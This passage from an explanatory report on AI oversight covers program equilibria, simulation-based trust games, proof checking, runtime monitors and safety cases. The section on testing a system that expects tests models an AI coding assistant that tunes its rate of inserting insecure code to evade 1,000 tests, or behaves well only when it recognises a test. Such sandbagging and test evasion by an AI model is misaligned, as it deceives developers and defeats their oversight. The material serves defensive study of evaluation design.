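2. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
3. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

The theorem that stops an agent from certifying its successor also makes cooperation possible here. The two FairBots don't need the same code or even the same programming language. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough.

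FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely defect. LaVictoire and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They don't think it is unkind to defect against a program that always cooperates. You could describe a cold virus as "cooperating" when it doesn't mutate into something worse, but you don't owe it help in spreading to other people.

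Proofs about a program are hard to find if the program is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to simulation and makes sure that it ends. Its program cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating. Each program in the chain then copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate. At 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. Against this program, a program that always defects gets a payoff of 3 with 5% probability and 1 otherwise. Its average is 1.1, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating.

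The two solutions are compatible, as Oesterheld showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). FairBot can prove that the randomly stopping program will cooperate with it, and when that program runs FairBot, it finds that FairBot cooperates.

With three players, random stopping may not be enough to end the simulations. Each program has to run two others, each of which has to run two more, so new simulations can start faster than old ones stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to more players. The programs can reach the widest range of stable outcomes when they all share one source of random numbers, which lets every simulation at the same level stop together. Without a shared source, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all the stable outcomes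 that programs reading each other's text can.

### Trusting an AI you can simulate

People usually have to pay to simulate an AI system, and the system's owner may not be able to simulate them. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to defect, in which case the AI takes all her money. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and find out which it will do. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

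| | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it without checking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it and trusts it only if it cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks out, so neither gains anything. With simulation, they can't settle into Alice always checking and Bobble always cooperating. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by not checking, and if she never checked, Bobble would defect.

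In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. For Alice to be willing both to check and to trust blindly, the two must earn her the same on average. If Bobble defects with probability d, this means

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7,

so d = 0.07. Bobble must likewise earn the same from cooperating as from defecting. Cooperating always earns 25, and defecting earns 150 when Alice trusts blindly, with probability t:

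25 = 150t,

so t = 1/6. Bobble therefore defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates the AI five times in six. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. Alice loses her savings only when Bobble defects and she doesn't check, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

Alice simulates Bobble five times in six at any cost between 0 and $20,000, because that is how often she must check to make defecting no better for Bobble than cooperating. Lower costs instead make Bobble defect less often, only 1% of the time when simulation costs $1,000. But the old equilibrium also remains. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, checking isn't worth $7,000, so she walks out.

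Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that simulation can help both players in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, provided it takes few enough resources. In other games it does harm. Suppose two people are considering starting a business, and the first would protect the profits with a password. If the second could simulate the first choosing the password, the second could steal the money. The first would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were impossible.

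Even free, optional simulation can hurt the person who has it. In one game, the simulator normally gets 2. Once the other player knows that the simulator can see their move and will make the best reply, they can switch to a move where the best reply earns the simulator only 1.

### Random choices

In the trust game, the simulation reveals exactly what the AI will do. Running a copy of a language model usually reveals only how likely each action is, because the model picks its words at random. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues found that this randomness can remove the benefit of simulation altogether (*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, 2024).

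In their version, Alice and an AI's owner, Bob, each gain 20 if the AI cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2 and tells Alice the probability that the AI will cooperate. An AI that cooperates 99% of the time would earn Bob more than one that always cooperates, and Alice would still trust it. Bob can keep lowering the probability to 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice expects to break even by trusting the AI. She has already paid for the simulation by then, so its cost doesn't affect her decision. But if she expects to gain nothing by trusting the AI, she has no reason to pay for the simulation in the first place. The only equilibrium is again for her to walk out.

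Simulation helps again if Alice can partly trust the AI. Suppose she can make a smaller, safer investment that gains each side 10 if the AI cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses only 25 and Bob gains 25. The AI can't tell which investment she has made. If it cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the smaller investment, which is worse for Bob. So Bob mostly submits an AI that cooperates 88% of the time. Alice then expects to gain about 5.9 by trusting it fully, which more than covers the cost of the simulation. Bob still sometimes submits an AI that always defects, but less often as simulation gets cheaper.

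### Testing a system that expects tests

A developer who tests copies of an AI system and releases it only if they behave well is in much the same position as Newcomb's predictor. A system that has the goal of being released has a reason to behave well whenever it might be one of the copies being tested.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) models a coding assistant that might deliberately write insecure code. A company runs 1,000 tests on the assistant, releases it if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. If a bad assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it was being tested, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing every test.

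A strategic assistant would choose its rate. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, can't remember earlier tasks, and cares only about how much insecure code it gets into real use. If it defects with probability p on every task, it expects to succeed

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

times. This is highest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it does, it will write insecure code about ten times in real use. By the 3/N rule, 1,000 clean tests rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so the assistant's best rate is one that the tests can't rule out. Still, the tests catch it 63% of the time and keep it well behaved on almost every task.

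The result depends heavily on what the assistant values. According to the paper's formula, if a task done honestly in real use is worth even 1/1,001 as much to the assistant as a successful defection, its best choice is never to defect. Defecting would risk losing 10,000 honest tasks for a few dishonest ones. These are toy models, and Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their numbers as facts about real systems. The models also assume that the testers recognise every defection. The tests would do less to deter an assistant that could write insecure code that went unnoticed or looked like an honest mistake.

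Evaluation awareness changes the result, because an assistant that can always recognise a test will behave well in all 1,000 and defect as often as it likes afterwards. An assistant that can't recognise every test can also avoid defecting in tests if it sometimes sees something in real use that could never appear in a test, such as a digital signature that the testers can't forge. It can behave well until it sees one. Running more tests won't catch either assistant, because neither ever defects in a test.

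If the telltale signs appear only in tests, the assistant's best strategy may be to defect whenever it sees no sign. Extra tests can then catch it if some of them contain no sign. So before adding tests, testers should ask whether real use contains anything they can't reproduce.

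## How can overseers combine proofs, estimates and tests?

Overseers can prove properties of a system's simple parts, test the parts nobody can prove anything about, and write down their assumptions about the rest. The table shows four ways to divide the work.

| Arrangement | What someone proves or checks | What runs | What people assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the output | One particular answer | The system, before anyone relies on the answer | The question was stated correctly |
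| A barrier around an agent | The barrier enforces its rule | The agent, behind the barrier | Every relevant action passes through the barrier |
| Guaranteed safe AI | The system is safe in a mathematical model of the world | The system, once it has a certificate | The model allows for whatever really happens |
| A safety case | Whichever parts of the argument people can prove | Tests of the other parts | The links between the parts |

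### Checking an answer instead of predicting it

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A matrix is a table of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claimed product with about n². To check that A times B is C, the checker tosses a coin for each column to make a list of 0s and 1s. The checker multiplies B by the list and A by the result, then multiplies C by the original list and compares the two results.

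If C is right, the two results always match. If C has a wrong entry, they differ at least half the time. The coin flip for that entry's column determines whether its error is included, and for any given outcome of the other flips, the errors in that row can cancel out if this coin lands heads or if it lands tails, but not both. After 20 rounds, a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing. For matrices with 10,000 rows, those 20 rounds take about 6 billion multiplications, while the textbook method takes a trillion.

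An interactive proof extends this idea to problems where the answer alone is hard to check. A verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has done the work and may be lying. Suppose the prover must add up 3x + y + 2xy over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the total is 10, but the prover claims 12.

1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is 8x + 1, which gives 1 and 9 for the two values of x. These add up to 10, so the prover has to send a false formula, such as 8x + 2.
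2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 42, so the prover must now defend 42 as the total over y when x is 5. The true total is 41.
3. The verifier asks for the original expression with x = 5, as a formula in y. The truth is 11y + 15. The prover sends 10y + 16, which gives 16 and 26, a total of 42.
4. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 86, but the original expression gives 15 + 7 + 70 = 92, which exposes the lie.

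Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false claim goes undetected only if the verifier picks a crossing point. With a million numbers to choose from, the chance of this across the two rounds is at most about two in a million. The method saves no work when there are only four cases. But a similar expression with 100 variables has 2^100 cases, and the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one calculation of the original expression.

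Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that, if the prover is powerful enough, a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long the solution takes. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made this more practical in *Delegating Computation* (2008), where the prover needs only a realistic amount of computing power. Their method suits computations that split into a small number of layers, where the steps in each layer run in parallel. The verifier's work grows roughly with the length of the input plus the number of layers.

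Delegation doesn't contradict the time hierarchy theorem, which applies to predictors that work alone. When an overseer delegates, somebody else has already run the program, so delegation doesn't help if running it is dangerous. Delegation also shows only that the program produced this output, not that the output is good.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, but according to Xena, the three withdrawn ones did not.

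That is weaker evidence for Lean than it seems. The three manuscripts failed because of the same error, so they count as one case, and more than half of all the manuscripts had no Lean code. A better reason to trust the others is that Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, and a step with the wrong sign normally doesn't.

But Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may not be the theorem in the manuscript. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

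The difference between a formal statement and the intended theorem can be easy to miss. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

Longer statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine the theorem's meaning, and Xena's blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence against mistakes that would have made the theorem false but, as with program specifications,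 not against mistakes that made it too weak.

Checking a proof can also be a large job. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking may also involve running untrusted code. The blogger isolated the proof's code before compiling it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete the user's files.

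### Putting a barrier around an agent

People can check a proof before they use it, but an agent can delete a file before anyone reviews its work. An overseer can put a monitor between the agent and its tools that checks each action before it happens and blocks any that would break a rule. Unlike a filter that looks at each output separately, a monitor can take the agent's earlier actions into account.

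*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes treating an agent's run as a log of events and writing rules about the log. One example rule is that an agent may delete a resource only if the log already shows that the agent owns it. A monitor can enforce this by keeping a list of the resources the agent owns, as in this invented run.

| The agent's request | Resources on the list beforehand | Decision |
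|---|---|---|
| Create report.txt | None | Allow, and add report.txt to the list |
| Read budget.xls | report.txt | Allow |
| Delete budget.xls | report.txt | Block |
| Delete report.txt | report.txt | Allow |

The list starts empty, and the monitor adds a resource only when the log records that the agent owns it. The monitor allows a deletion only if the resource is on the list. So no series of requests can make the monitor allow a deletion unless the log first recorded that the agent owned the resource. This proof covers every agent, including ones much smarter than the overseer, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its requests.

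The rule checks only whether the agent owned the resource at some earlier point in the session, so an agent that created a file and then handed it to somebody else could still delete it. Barke and Murali list a separate rule that forbids using a permission after someone has revoked it, and a monitor could enforce both rules.

A monitor can also make an agent complete its checks in the right order. In another example, an agent handling order 4821 looks up the order, reads the returns policy and tries to issue a refund of $127. The monitor blocks the refund because it has recorded that the customer has not yet sent the item back. The agent then changes its plan and asks for confirmation of the return.

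All of this assumes that the monitor detects everything that matters. An agent that can run any command could overwrite a file with blanks, which has the same effect as deleting it but is a different command. Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and replies, without breaking a rule that covers only reading and replying. They suggest blocking every action that a rule doesn't explicitly allow. That would stop the leak, but also any harmless actions that nobody thought to list.

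Even the log can be ambiguous about whether a run obeyed a rule. Suppose an agent must release a file before acquiring it again, and it passes the file to a sub-agent. One log might record the release before the sub-agent starts, and another after it finishes. The same run can then obey the rule in one log and break it in the other.

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at some definite point. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. "Never delete what you don't own" is one, because the forbidden deletion is the violation. Several useful kinds of rule don't qualify:

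- A rule may require something to happen eventually, such as releasing every locked file. However long the agent has kept the file, it might still release it later. Adding a deadline turns this into a rule that a monitor can check.
- A rule may compare different runs. For example, an agent's answer should not depend on what an untrusted web page contains. One run can't show what the agent would have answered if the page had been different. A monitor can instead block any answer that uses information from the page, but this is stricter than the original rule.
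- A rule may limit a probability, such as requiring that at most one run in a million ends badly. No single run can violate it.

Rules with vague terms, such as "never pay a fraudulent invoice", are also a problem. The monitor could use a language model to classify each invoice, but then the barrier is only as accurate as that model.

Blocking an action must also be safe. A monitor can block a refund at any time, but it can't safely block every command from a program that is landing an aircraft. Engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller with a simple, well-understood one. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still land the plane, so it has to predict how the plane will move.

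### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out a general version of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system either meets the specification or has a probability of violating it that is below some limit.

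Suppose an AI system recommends doses of insulin. In the world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 points, and the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below 4. For a patient at 10, the verifier can certify any dose up to 2 units, since 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The system may choose a dose by any method, even one nobody understands. The verifier would reject a dose of 3 units, although a patient with an average response of 2 points per unit would end up at 4.

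Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that people can prove things about symbols but not about the physical world, and that the worst dangers from AI involve things nobody can model well enough, such as human biology. A patient who has skipped a meal might respond to insulin more strongly than the model allows, and would then be in danger even though the proof was still valid.

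One reply is that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as its range, here 1 to 3, includes each patient's actual response. If doctors are less sure, they can widen the range to between 1 and 6. The verifier will then certify only 1 unit, which makes the system less useful but keeps it safe. Doctors can also compare the model with patients' actual responses and stop relying on it when one falls outside the range.

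This reply works for insulin because doctors know roughly how strong a response can be. It works less well for an agent that can send any email to anyone. A realistic model of how people might respond would include some disastrous responses to almost any message, so the verifier would have to reject nearly every message or rely on probabilities that nobody can justify.

AI systems now write proofs at a far larger scale than in 2024, which helps with the verifier but does little to improve the world model. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme under Dalrymple that aimed at contained problems such as balancing an electricity grid. No general-purpose AI agent yet comes with a guarantee of this kind. For now the approach seems most promising where engineers already have good models, as they do for power grids.

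### Safety cases

When no single proof or test can show whether a system is safe, developers can write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

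A company might write a safety case to show that an AI agent paying 10,000 invoices a month will keep average fraud losses below $20,000 a month. The company has proved that a barrier blocks every payment above $1,000. It has also tested the agent on 3,000 realistic invoices without a mistake, so by the 3/N rule the failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. At that rate, the agent would make at most about ten bad payments a month on average and lose at most about $10,000.

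Neither piece of evidence would be enough alone. The tests give an upper bound on how often the agent makes a bad payment, but not on how large that payment is. The barrier limits the size of each payment, but an agent that paid only fraudulent invoices could still lose $10 million a month. The barrier would still work if conditions changed, but the test result might no longer hold. If forgers found a trick that worked on 5% of invoices, the agent would make about 500 bad payments a month and lose up to $500,000. That is far above the objective, though no single payment would exceed $1,000.

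A safety case should state the assumptions that connect its parts. Here, the assumptions are that the test invoices resemble the real ones, that the agent didn't behave better because it recognised the test, and that it can pay people only through the barrier. If an argument needs five independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, there is only a 77% chance that all five are true.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested that developers could argue that the systems of the time were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more dangerous systems, developers would have to argue that safeguards were effective or that the system wouldn't use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. It has become much harder to argue that models can't hack well enough to cause one, now that Claude models have broken into real organisations' systems during tests.

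In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. But OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

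OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, and a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Tests can establish that response time fairly well, but it doesn't include the time before a person or program gives the order. A safety case would therefore also need evidence about how soon a monitor would notice trouble, and the monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning mostly missed it.

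Writing a safety case doesn't ensure that its argument is honest. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A developer that wants to release a model is under similar pressure to assume that it is safe, which is a good reason to have outsiders look for the assumption most likely to be false.

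### Is another test worth the cost?

Every test and proof takes time and money, so an overseer has to decide which to do next and when to stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald studied this problem for bounded reasoners around 1990. They pointed out that a reasoner can't know what a computation will reveal without doing it, so it has to estimate in advance how useful the result will be. Computing is useful only because it may improve a decision:

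value of a computation = expected result of deciding afterwards − expected result of deciding now − cost.

If no possible result would change the decision, the computation is worth nothing, however interesting it is.

Suppose the company with the payment agent has finished its 3,000 clean runs and is deciding whether to release the agent. It believes two faults are still possible. A common fault would make the agent fail on one invoice in 1,000. A rare fault would make it send money to a stranger's account, but only in a situation the tests never create.

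| | No fault | Common fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Result of releasing the agent | +$300,000 | −$3 million | −$3 million |

Keeping the agent back earns nothing. Releasing it now has an expected result of

0.94 × $300,000 − 0.06 × $3,000,000 = $102,000,

so without further evidence the company should release it.

The company could first do another 3,000 test runs for $30,000. These would catch the common fault 95% of the time, and the company would then hold the agent back and avoid losing $3 million. The expected saving is 0.01 × 0.95 × $3,000,000 = $28,500, which is $1,500 less than the tests cost.

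The company could instead spend $90,000 trying to prove that the payment software never sends money to an account outside an approved list. This property is narrow, since a supplier on the list could still send a fraudulent invoice. Suppose the attempt either succeeds, which rules out the rare fault, or exposes the fault. The expected improvement is then 0.05 × $3,000,000 = $150,000, or $60,000 after the cost of the attempt. The company should pay for the proof attempt and skip the extra tests.

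That conclusion depends on the 5%. If the probability of the rare fault were below 3%, the proof would cost more than it was worth. The company can't estimate this probability from its clean runs, because the tests never create the situation that triggers the fault. It has to rely on judgement, or on how often similar software has had such faults.

The size of the possible loss also matters. If either fault would cost $300 million, the company should not release the agent on the present evidence. Paying for only the extra tests or only the proof would waste money, because the remaining fault would still be too likely to justify release. If the company did both and found nothing, the chance of a fault would fall to about one in 2,000, which is low enough to justify release. Averaged over all the possible results, doing both would be worth $132,000, slightly more than the $120,000 cost.

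Russell and Wefald's practical methods generally valued each computation on its own, as if the reasoner had to act immediately afterwards. An overseer who did the same here would reject both the tests and the proof, even though they were worth doing together.
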